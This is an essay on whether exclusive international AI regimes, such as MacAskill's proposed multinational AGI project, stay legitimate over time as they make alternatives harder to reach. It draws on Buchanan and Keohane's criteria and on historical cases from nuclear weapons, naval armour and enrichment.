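# How an exclusive AI regime changes the alternatives it is judged against

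## Exclusive AI regimes and the test of comparative benefit

An exclusive AI regime is an international arrangement that lets some states, or one joint project, develop frontier AI and bars or prevents the rest from doing so. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An excluded state is one that the regime bars from frontier development, even if it has joined the regime in a lesser role and receives money or access in return.

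People who favour an exclusive AI regime usually argue that excluded states give something up but would do worse in an open race between the great powers, or with one country controlling the technology, than under an arrangement that shares some of the gains with them. That may well be true when the regime starts, but it becomes harder to assess later because the regime also changes the alternatives. A country that hasn't trained a large model for fifteen years has probably lost the engineers who could do it, and starting again will cost far more than starting at the beginning would have. The regime then looks good compared with the remaining alternatives, and may look better every year without delivering anything more. Anyone judging it therefore has to decide whether to compare it with the alternatives its founders had, those available today, or those that would be available today if the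 regime had not removed them.

### MacAskill's proposal

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, sets out a fairly complete design for such a regime in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). He proposes that a group of governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and includes a draft treaty, meant as an interim arrangement.

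Five of the nine founding members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four have leverage over the semiconductor supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to participate. China, Taiwan and everyone else may join later by buying equity and accepting the rules.

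Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, half of it split equally among them and half by population. Later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies can buy some of it too, but only countries vote. Most questions need a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and, according to MacAskill's summary, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Together the founders hold 67%, just enough to carry a major decision without other votes.

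The regime is exclusive because it bans frontier training outside the project. Members agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that go into training) unless the project approves the run and can verify that the model won't gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to cross the same threshold without permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members.

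Non-members in good standing receive a fraction of the profits, paid access to the models that the project opens up, trade in AI-made products, a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, and a promise that AI won't be used to violate their sovereignty. Members also get influence over decisions and the ability to buy frontier chips, so even a non-member that behaves impeccably cannot buy the hardware for its own programme. Countries that are not in good standing get none of these benefits and lose all AI-related trade. The draft treats who is in good standing as a major decision, and the founders can pass major decisions by themselves.

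Membership alone doesn't end exclusion either. A small country that buys half a percent of the equity is a member, but it isn't allowed to train its own frontier models, and it falls short of the 1% of investment needed for a board seat. The design does check American power. Every founder's leadership has access to kill switches for the data centres, and the founders hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These checks protect the other eight founders from the United States, but an excluded state has no switch and no part of the weights.

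MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but accepts it because he thinks nothing broader may be feasible. He argues that a developer without close competitors could slow down or pause for a few months while AI capabilities are rising fastest, and that a coalition would make it harder for one government to end up in sole control. He compares his proposal with a project run by the US government alone, regulated private companies, and a global project under the UN. He writes that whether his version is desirable "depends on what the realistic alternatives are". He makes a similar comparison in his case to other governments, which would have little control over AGI and little share in its benefits if the United States built it alone. He holds the overall view tentatively, describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the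 specifics to be wrong.

An exclusive regime could also take the form of a nonproliferation treaty or supply-chain control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models a Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Under this agreement, states without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Under supply-chain control, the few states that design and make advanced chips, or the machines for making them, decide who may buy them and need no treaty with the buyers.

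### What exists in December 2026

No exclusive AI regime is in force as of December 2026. There are partial controls, mostly American, and a good many talks.

The closest control is the US export rule on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department rewrote with effect from 19 November. The main change, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world if they know it supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule therefore affects rented computing power as well as shipped hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters also need licences for five more destinations (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and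 Thailand), with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had included a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a control on exporting model weights. The government had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The US government also still licenses some chip sales to China. These are supply-chain controls that one government can revise at will. They make frontier development more expensive in some countries, but they require licences for goods rather than banning training, and they include nothing like MacAskill's package of benefits for those who go without.

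The talks between Washington and Beijing concern AI risk and leave both countries free to build. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted on 13 November that he had not said whether the channel was working yet. The Shenzhen summit a few days later brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders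 agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this.

Broader efforts are at an earlier stage. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call, which France published on 9 November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. President Macron wants countries to make acceptance of its principles a condition of market access, which would give it some force. For now, the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The text leans away from exclusivity, with signatories speaking of AI that is "widely available to all" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). At a summit in Barbados later in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common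 framework for AI risk. A US pledge, which does not bind other countries, followed in early December, when the White House said that six US companies had committed to minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

A regime like the one MacAskill proposes would need American leadership, and the current administration opposes the idea. At the UN Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. MacAskill anticipated this sort of obstacle. He thinks the details are worth working out early in case an event suddenly changes the politics and leaders who have to move quickly adopt whatever plan is available.

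### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

If leaders adopted such a plan, excluded states would want to know whether they had reason to respect it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a standard that suits the comparative defence well. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council.

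Legitimacy here means the right to rule. An institution has that right when its officials are morally justified in making rules and in using penalties and rewards to secure compliance. The people who live under the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on their approving of each rule. Whether people believe the institution has the right to rule is a separate, sociological question, so an exclusive AI regime's popularity, or lack of it, does not establish whether it is legitimate.

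The test of comparative benefit is deliberately less demanding than full justice. States disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only institutions it considered fully just, hardly any institution would get enough support to function. Progress towards justice also depends on working institutions.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the ongoing consent of democratic states as presumptively necessary for legitimacy but insufficient, in part because staying out would often harm a weak state too much. They write that participation in the WTO is "hardly voluntary" for such a state. This is at least as true for a country that must choose between good standing and the loss of all AI-related trade. Its signature is weak evidence that the terms are acceptable, so the regime has to be judged more by what it does.

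They give three substantive criteria for that. First, the institution must be minimally acceptable morally, which means it must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. Second, it must have integrity, which means it must not show a pattern of egregious departures from its own procedures and declared goals. Their example of a failure of integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq, where more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Third, it must provide comparative benefit.

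Comparative benefit matters most for the question at hand, and the exact wording counts. An institution's legitimacy comes into doubt if there is an institutional alternative that

- provides "significantly greater benefits",
- is feasible,
- is "accessible without excessive transition costs", and
- meets the criterion of minimal moral acceptability.

An alternative counts against the institution only if it meets every condition on the list. A slightly better alternative doesn't qualify, and neither does a much better one that would be ruinous to reach. Buchanan and Keohane allow this slack because they value stability in institutions and do not equate legitimacy with maximum efficiency. They don't quantify "significantly" or "excessive". Transition costs here cover whatever it takes to move from the existing regime to the alternative, including rebuilding lost skills and industry. The regime's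 own past conduct can raise these costs, so an alternative can drop out of the comparison simply because the regime has made it hard to reach. Buchanan and Keohane don't discuss this possibility, and they remark in passing that comparative benefit concerns only the current situation.

They call the criteria "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. An institution has a stronger claim to rule the more of them it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them. They do not treat the criteria as strictly necessary, because an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. Failing on comparative benefit would therefore weaken an exclusive AI regime's claim but not necessarily defeat it.

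Buchanan and Keohane mention extraordinary circumstances that can excuse a failure of integrity, such as when no feasible and accessible alternative arrangement exists, life without any institution would be grim enough, and the institution has the means and the will to correct its fault. The first two conditions again concern alternatives. A regime that has removed its competitors would therefore find it easier both to pass the test of comparative benefit and to excuse a failure of integrity.

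The standard may also be too lenient for an exclusive AI regime. Buchanan and Keohane set aside a stronger notion of legitimacy, common in writing about the state, that includes a right to use coercion to keep other actors out of the institution's domain. They consider it too strong for global institutions, which generally claim no such authority. An exclusive AI regime does claim something close to it, since by definition it keeps others out. It therefore seems reasonable to treat their criteria as the minimum such a regime should meet. Buchanan and Keohane also demand transparency, so that outsiders can check whether an institution meets the criteria.

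### Three baselines

A baseline is the situation one compares the regime's results with. Buchanan and Keohane's condition mentions "an alternative" without a date, and once a regime has been running for a while, one can date the alternative in at least three ways.

- The founding baseline consists of the alternatives that were open when the regime was set up.
- The current baseline consists of the alternatives that can be reached from where the world stands at the time of judgment.
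- The removed-alternatives baseline consists of the alternatives that would be reachable now if the regime had not closed them.

Closing an alternative here means making it impossible, or much more costly or slower to reach than it would otherwise have been. An actor could do this without prohibiting anything, for example by buying up the world's supply of a scarce chip.

The founding baseline and the removed-alternatives baseline differ, although neither is limited to the alternatives the regime has left available. Suppose that in year 5 researchers find a much cheaper way to train large models, and a dozen excluded states plan a shared laboratory under strict safety rules. In year 8 the regime tightens its chip controls and the plan collapses. The laboratory was not open to the founders in year 0, because nobody knew the method, and by year 15 the regime has put it out of reach, so only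 the removed-alternatives baseline includes it.

The founding baseline can also include options that the removed-alternatives baseline leaves out. The founders may have had an option that later disappeared for reasons unrelated to the regime, such as a rival project whose intended host country fell into civil war. The removed-alternatives baseline excludes that option because it would have disappeared even without the regime.

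### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the verdict can depend on the baseline. It compares the yearly benefit to one excluded state, in arbitrary units, under three arrangements: the exclusive regime, no agreement, and an inclusive regime that would open frontier development to every state that accepts common safety rules. Moving to the inclusive regime has a transition cost, which the table spreads over the years so that it can be subtracted from the yearly benefit. For instance, a one-time cost of 400 units spread over ten years is 40 a year, ignoring interest. In this example, "significantly greater" means greater by more than 10 units.

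| Alternatives in the comparison | Exclusive regime | No agreement | Inclusive regime after transition cost | Best alternative minus exclusive regime | Comparative benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding baseline (year 0) | 60 expected | 40 | 65 − 10 = 55 | −5 | Passes |
| Current baseline (year 15) | 50 | 30 | 75 − 40 = 35 | −15 | Passes |
| Removed-alternatives baseline (year 15, had nothing been closed) | 50 | 45 | 75 − 10 = 65 | +15 | Fails |

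The founders' case holds up, because they expected the excluded state to get 60 under the regime and the best it could have had otherwise was 55. By year 15 the state gets only 50, less than the founders forecast. But the best alternative that anyone can still reach would give it 35, so the regime's lead has grown from 5 to 15. Compared with the alternatives available today, the regime has a stronger claim than when it began.

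The closures explain this result. In year 15 the inclusive regime would be worth 75 a year before transition costs in every row. The transition actually costs 40, but it would have cost 10 if the regime had closed nothing. The closures have also cut the value of having no agreement from 45 to 30, since the state has fewer skills and suppliers to fall back on. If the comparison assumes the closures never happened, the inclusive regime beats the exclusive one by 15, and the exclusive regime fails the test.

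The verdicts don't depend much on how the table treats two points that Buchanan and Keohane leave open. Their condition refers to institutional alternatives, and having no agreement is arguably not one, but it is never the best option in the table, so excluding it doesn't change the verdicts. They also rule out alternatives with excessive transition costs, whereas the table subtracts those costs. If a cost of 10 is tolerable and one of 40 is excessive, their test gives the same three verdicts.

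Whether the regime passes the test depends on the size of the transition cost. With the regime at 50 and a margin of 10, the regime fails if the inclusive alternative is worth more than 60 a year after costs. In year 15, this happens whenever the transition cost is below 15. An evaluator who accepts every other number in the table must still choose between the transition cost of 40 that the excluded state would actually face and the 10 it would have faced if the regime had not changed its options.

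## How a regime closes off its alternatives

The worked example uses made-up numbers, but alternatives have become harder to reach in real cases involving nuclear weapons, naval armour and ordinary technology markets. A regime can affect an alternative in four ways.

- It can make the alternative impossible, so that nobody outside could carry it out at any price. A country can't make the most advanced chips if the only seller of a necessary machine refuses to supply it and nobody else knows how to build one.
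- It can make the alternative dearer. The dozen states that wanted a shared laboratory might still be able to build one, but they would first have to retrain engineers and pay far more for hardware.
- It can make the alternative slower. The same laboratory might open eight years after the decision to build it instead of two.
- It can lead people to forget the alternative. Those who knew how to do the work have retired or died, and their notes aren't enough for anyone else to repeat it.

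These effects change the test of comparative benefit in different ways. The test excludes an alternative that has become impossible, or one whose transition costs have become excessive. Buchanan and Keohane's condition doesn't mention delay, but delay postpones an alternative's benefits and gives the regime time to react. A forgotten alternative might be feasible and even easy to adopt, but nobody, including evaluators, can describe it well enough to compare it.

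In practice, cost, delay and impossibility overlap. Rediscovering a lost method takes money and time, and a slow project can become impossible if a rival has long enough to stop it. Complete impossibility seems rare in the historical record, and most of the evidence concerns cost and delay.

### Skills that decay without practice

Most people can ride a bicycle, but few could write instructions that would teach someone else to ride one. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge: knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a diagram, can be stored in a library for a century, but tacit knowledge passes from person to person and may die out if nobody learns it from the last generation that has it.

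The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi asked in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) whether this could happen to the atomic bomb. The usual view was that nobody could uninvent it, since so much of the physics is public. The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, accounts of how other countries acquired the bomb, and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they dealt with how designers work, not with particular designs.

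Turning the idea of the atomic bomb into a working weapon took a great deal of further work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943. But by 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on practical problems such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles and firing detonators at almost the same instant.

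Designers still needed experience even with computers. By the late 1980s American designers had programs of up to a million lines, but they told the two sociologists that the programs still left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosive yield came within 25% of it. They decided when to trust the programs using judgment built up over years of designing and testing. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. Interviewees said that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers at the time, and another estimated about seventy.

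The Soviet bomb programme comes closest to an experiment on the value of tacit knowledge. Its scientists tried to copy the first American bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. Even with Stalin's full backing, they took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and their chief designer later said that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. They spent part of that time building an industry to produce plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole delay.

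MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped for long enough, say two generations, the skill might vanish. Later engineers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent it, and that might be no easier the second time. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention. They also suggest that in a world with good intelligence agencies and open borders, other countries might detect such an effort before it succeeded. This last point may matter most for an exclusive AI regime, because an alternative is closed off once the skill would take so long to recover that the regime could notice and intervene, even if the skill hasn't disappeared.

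The study qualifies its conclusion. Later engineers would know that a bomb is possible, which would keep them from giving up after early failures. They could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and a crude weapon might need much less judgment than the sophisticated ones the interviewees had designed. Some of the testimony also came from people who were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing and had reason to stress how much they would lose.

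The end of American nuclear testing offers evidence both that skills fade without practice and that they can be preserved. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the agency in charge of the warheads, said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. But according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, new experimental facilities and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation. Skills can thus at least partly outlive the practice that produced them if a state pays for a good substitute. An excluded state would need both the money and permission to do the same.

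### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank, a material in the American W76 submarine-launched warhead, shows how hard it can be to recover a lost skill. The United States made it in the 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the W76 in 2000. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, says that by then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

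NNSA considered an easier substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The agency planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years perfecting the process, but the plant opened about a year late, which halved that time. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008.

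The overrun came to $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing Fogbank production, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the wait.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit shows bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO does blame management, finding that NNSA had recognised the risk and planned for it, and that carrying out the plan might have prevented the delay. But the plan called for a new plant and two years of trials to relearn something the United States had once known how to do. Better managers might have saved the $69 million, but they would still have had to pay for the plant and the trials.

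The amount was also small relative to the programme's estimated cost, about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA gave for the W76 in fiscal year 2009. GAO warns that these estimates changed with the agency's accounting rules, so the percentage is rough. The case suggests that a rich state with working laboratories, a surviving pilot plant and nobody trying to stop it can recover a forgotten process with a modest delay, but an excluded state might have none of these advantages.

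### Armour plate after the Washington Treaty

A state can lose more than skills. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling all of them. That is the goal in disarmament, but the same process can happen to an industry that its government later wants to restore.

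One example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. It limited their fleets of capital ships (the largest warships) and, with a few exceptions, banned building new ones for ten years. Much of the British industry that depended on these ships was in Sheffield. The chairman of John Brown, a steelmaker there, estimated that the city had made about 70% of the armour for British warships before the First World War.

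The industry was in trouble before the treaty. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, which uses the records of four companies, describes a wave of cancelled orders once the war ended. In August 1919 the government told the armed services to plan their budgets on the assumption of no war for ten years. By 1920 John Brown had "no further use for the armour department". Hadfields, which made armour-piercing shells, suggested that the Admiralty either pay £50,000 a year to preserve the company's plant or keep a fifth of its capacity in use. The Admiralty did no more than extend an old agreement, which it let lapse in 1922.

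Orders then briefly recovered. In October 1921 the Admiralty ordered armour for four new battlecruisers, including 9,700 tons from John Brown, which expected this to keep its plant busy for two years. That is about 4,850 tons a year, close to the annual capacity of 5,000 to 7,000 tons that its works committee had recommended in 1920. The government suspended the work in November, and the treaty ended it. Cammell Laird, another Sheffield company, dropped a £250,000 plan to modernise its armour department. Beardmore in Glasgow had received £4.2 million of orders by that November and carried out only £11,000 worth.

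This order of events helps to separate the two causes. Peace and tight budgets explain the collapse of 1919 and 1920. The treaty explains the loss of the 1921 orders, which would have kept John Brown almost fully employed for about two years, and it ruled out most replacements for a decade. It is unclear what the Admiralty would have ordered next without a treaty. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval armaments manufacture, says the assumption of ten years without war remained in force until 1932. Budgets would therefore probably have stayed tight anyway.

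Idle armour plant was hard to use for anything else. A John Brown director wrote in 1922 that the men had taken years to train and that the plant could do only the work it was designed for. Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, finds that the Clyde's warship builders also could not find profitable work for their naval capacity. He blames the shortage of naval contracts for most of their financial difficulties by 1931, though only Beardmore's failed.

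The government eventually acted to keep some of the capacity. In 1923 the Admiralty was offering no specific grant for plant that would stand idle (Hansard, 1923). Three years later a member of Parliament pointed out that Britain had five armour-plate plants, although one could supply all the cruisers it was allowed to build until 1931 (Hansard, 1926). Later that month the minister explained that the Admiralty was by then giving each manufacturer a share of the orders, at prices that took account of the higher cost of small quantities (Hansard, 1926). In 1927 he told Parliament that the navy paid only for armour it had ordered (Hansard, 1927).

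The plants had been kept open, but they were not ready for rearmament. *Planning and Profits* reports that by 1937 shortages of skills and plant were holding up rearmament, and that large guns and armour plate were severe bottlenecks. The treaty was not the only cause, since the slump and years of low spending had also weakened the industry, and Britain was attempting the largest armaments drive in its history. The evidence supports the claim that heavy naval armaments had become slower to produce, but it doesn't show that the treaty had made them impossible to produce, or how much of the delay it caused.

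An exclusive AI regime would probably close off its alternatives more than the Washington Treaty did. The treaty restricted all five signatories, so none could build capital ships freely while the others stood idle. The Admiralty also expected to build again after 1931, so it had a reason to pay for spare capacity. Under an exclusive regime, members would keep developing AI, and an excluded state with no date for its return may decide that an idle industry isn't worth the money.

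### How an early lead grows

Skills and factories decay when people stop using them. An alternative can also fall behind while people are still using it, because its rival becomes more valuable with every new user. Economists call this increasing returns, and W. Brian Arthur gave a simple model of it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Some users naturally prefer A and others prefer B. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because suppliers learn from experience or users can share equipment. Each newcomer weighs their own preference together with this added usefulness and picks the technology that is better for them at that moment.

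Suppose a user who prefers B values it at 20 units more than A when neither has any adopters, and each earlier adopter adds 2 units to the value of a technology. Write *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the numbers who have already chosen each one. This user picks A when

2 × (*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) > 20,

that is, when A's lead is greater than 10. In general, the lead must exceed the user's preference for B divided by the gain per earlier adopter. A corresponding threshold applies to users who prefer A.

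While the lead stays between the two thresholds, everyone follows their own preference, and the lead rises and falls with the order in which users arrive. Eventually a run of similar users pushes it across a threshold. From then on both groups choose the same technology, so the lead can only grow. Arthur calls this lock-in. The winner needn't be the technology that would have served users best, because a few chance arrivals near the start can decide the outcome.

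In the model, reversing course also becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 units would get the next B-preferring user to choose B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to be more than 180, even though nobody has banned B or made it worse.

An exclusive AI regime could benefit from the same process if every state that joins brings money, data or customers. A state might prefer an inclusive regime and still join the exclusive one because so many others have. But if each new member adds less than the last and the gains eventually run out, the exclusive regime's lead may never outweigh a strong preference for the inclusive one, and the two can coexist. Users in Arthur's model also ignore what later users will do, whereas governments can negotiate before they choose.

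Negotiation becomes harder once the lead is large. Suppose, going slightly beyond Arthur's model, that existing adopters can switch. If A leads by 40, fifteen adopters would have to move to B to cut the lead to 10. An adopter that prefers B but moves alone would lose almost 60 units. All fifteen might be glad to move together, yet each might still wait for another to go first.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to path dependence, in which early steps make further steps in the same direction more attractive, so the timing of events affects where a society ends up. What a person gains by backing an institution often depends on how many others back it. People also invest in existing institutions by training for particular jobs and forming organisations around particular rules,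 and they would lose much of that investment if the rules changed.

A group that wins an early political contest may gain the power to write the rules for the next one. In MacAskill's design, for example, the founders could use their joint control of major decisions to make a rival harder to organise. Users of a popular technology, like those Arthur describes, don't normally gain the power to regulate its competitors.

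Pierson also thinks mistakes are harder to correct in politics than in markets. A firm with a better product can win customers and profits, and it can tell fairly quickly from prices whether it is succeeding. Political results are harder to measure and attribute, so participants may not learn that another institution would have worked better. Politicians often care most about the next few years, while the gains from replacing an institution come later. The people who design institutions may also make them hard to change so that their successors can't undo them.

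Pierson describes a tendency, which has exceptions. Some markets are badly locked in too, and states sometimes leave treaties. His comparison gives a reason to expect an international regime to outlast the conditions that made it the best choice, but no estimate of how much longer it would last.

### What carries over to AI

No exclusive AI regime is in force, so nobody has yet observed one closing off an alternative. Researchers have observed concentration and rising costs, which would make closure easier, but they still have to infer the effects of exclusion itself from other cases.

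Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that a small group of large technology companies controls leading AI research, and lists lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to become significant as AI spreads. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how strong lock-in is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A regime that excluded China would therefore start with a fairly small lead over its strongest outsider, although most other states are much further behind.

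Tacit knowledge probably matters in training large models, as it did in designing weapons. Full-scale attempts are expensive, so few people get to practise. Under MacAskill's draft, non-members could still train smaller models if they could get the hardware, so their engineers would be more likely to fall behind than to forget. They might still know how to train the kind of model that was common when the regime began, but lack the skill to train newer ones because they had never tried the methods regime members were using by then.

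The cost of training frontier models has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues, according to figures cited in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 80. A state that stayed out of frontier development for those years would face the whole increase at once, without the revenue and experience that companies inside the regime had gained.

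The regime would not cause the whole increase, though. Frontier training has become more expensive without any regime, and a treaty that limited the size of training runs might slow the trend. Finke also points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under a fixed limit on computing power. This implies that an excluded state could reach a given level of ability more cheaply over time, even while the frontier became more expensive. How much harder re-entry gets depends partly on whether the state needs to match the leaders or only needs a good model of its own.

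Nuclear weapons plants relied on workers who had learned to fill gaps in the written specifications, and an excluded state that tried to copy an advanced chip plant might find that it needs such workers too. But chips have a huge civilian market, which naval armour plate almost entirely lacked, so a manufacturer barred from making AI chips could keep many of its engineers employed on chips for cars and phones. It is uncertain whether exclusion would weaken or strengthen such an industry, since existing export controls have also given China a reason to build its own suppliers.

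Computing clusters are probably the easiest part to replace, if the state can buy chips and find enough electricity. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre (one that draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces) is 12 months, and that the fastest buildout of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. An excluded state that owned the chips could therefore replace lost clusters within a year or so, much faster than it could train a generation of experts. If the regime controlled the supply of chips, these construction times would be a poor guide to how long recovery would take.

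Even a few months could be long enough for the regime to react. Finke considers a treaty that caps training runs, and a state outside it that acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building. He recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice so they can stay ahead of the newcomer. His concern is safety, but the same warning time would help a regime preserve its lead over a harmless competitor. MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about detection also applies to AI, because a large construction site is hard to hide. The regime might tighten its chip controls or resume development before the outsider could finish.

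AI-assisted research could produce the strongest increasing returns, but the evidence for this is the least certain. If AI systems help to design their successors, whoever has the best systems improves fastest. Suppose outsiders start seven months behind and make 12 months of progress each year, while the regime makes 18. The gap grows by six months a year and reaches 37 months after five years. These speeds are invented. Much of the public information on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from laboratories' measurements of their own work, which outsiders can rarely check.

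MacAskill's draft would reserve much of this advantage for the project, since it rules out large training runs elsewhere that might produce a model able to automate AI research. The rule has a safety reason, which is that automated research could make AI progress too fast to control. But the rule would also deny excluded states the tool most likely to help them catch up, unless the project sold them access to its own research systems.

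## When exclusion produces rivals instead

Once a state is excluded, lost skills, rising costs and increasing returns can make an alternative harder to develop. But exclusion also gives the state reasons to build what it used to buy, and if it succeeds, the regime faces a competitor it helped to create.

### How denial creates a market

Suppose a domestic chip costs 100 to do the work that a foreign chip does for 60. When both are on sale, hardly anyone buys the domestic one, so its maker never gets the practice that would bring the cost down. If a foreign government then bans exports of the better chip, local buyers must pay 100 or go without, and the domestic maker gains customers. If its costs fall by 20% every time its total output doubles, three doublings bring them down to about 51, and the chip could compete after the ban ends. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the foreign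 maker's own learning. If the foreign chip costs 30 by then, the domestic one still needs protection.

Denial also makes dependence look risky. A buyer who fears losing a supplier may pay extra for a weaker product, and a government can defend a subsidy as insurance even when price alone wouldn't justify it. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report, Eric Xu of the Chinese electronics company Huawei concedes that Chinese AI chips perform worse than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed. Global Times' *Jensen Huang saga to speed China’s AI self-reliance*, a commentary in Chinese state media, says substitution is necessary because a new American rule could cut off supply overnight. Huawei and Chinese state media both have an interest in making the controls look futile, but the worry about supply is reasonable.

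### Enriched uranium and satellites

Worry about supply can lead countries to create a rival supplier even when they are free to buy from the existing one. In the 1960s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium used in power reactors outside the communist countries. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands could buy it, but they wanted a source of their own and a share of a growing market. Each had also done research on gas centrifuges, which use far less electricity than the American method, gaseous diffusion. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo and pooled their centrifuge work in what became the company Urenco. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new long-term orders because its plants were fully booked, which strengthened the case for a European supplier.

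Urenco eventually overtook the incumbent. When the last American diffusion plant closed in 2013, Urenco's plant in New Mexico was the only commercial enrichment plant left in the United States. This took about four decades, and Urenco's three founders were rich states with their own nuclear research, so the case is weak evidence about what a poorer state could do under an actual prohibition. Urenco also created a danger, because A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

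American satellite rules came closer to denial. After a scandal over technical help that American companies had given Chinese rocket engineers, Congress had commercial communications satellites moved to the list of controlled munitions in March 1999. The rules covered components too, so a European satellite with one controlled American part needed American permission to fly on a Chinese rocket. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites advertised as free of such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005.

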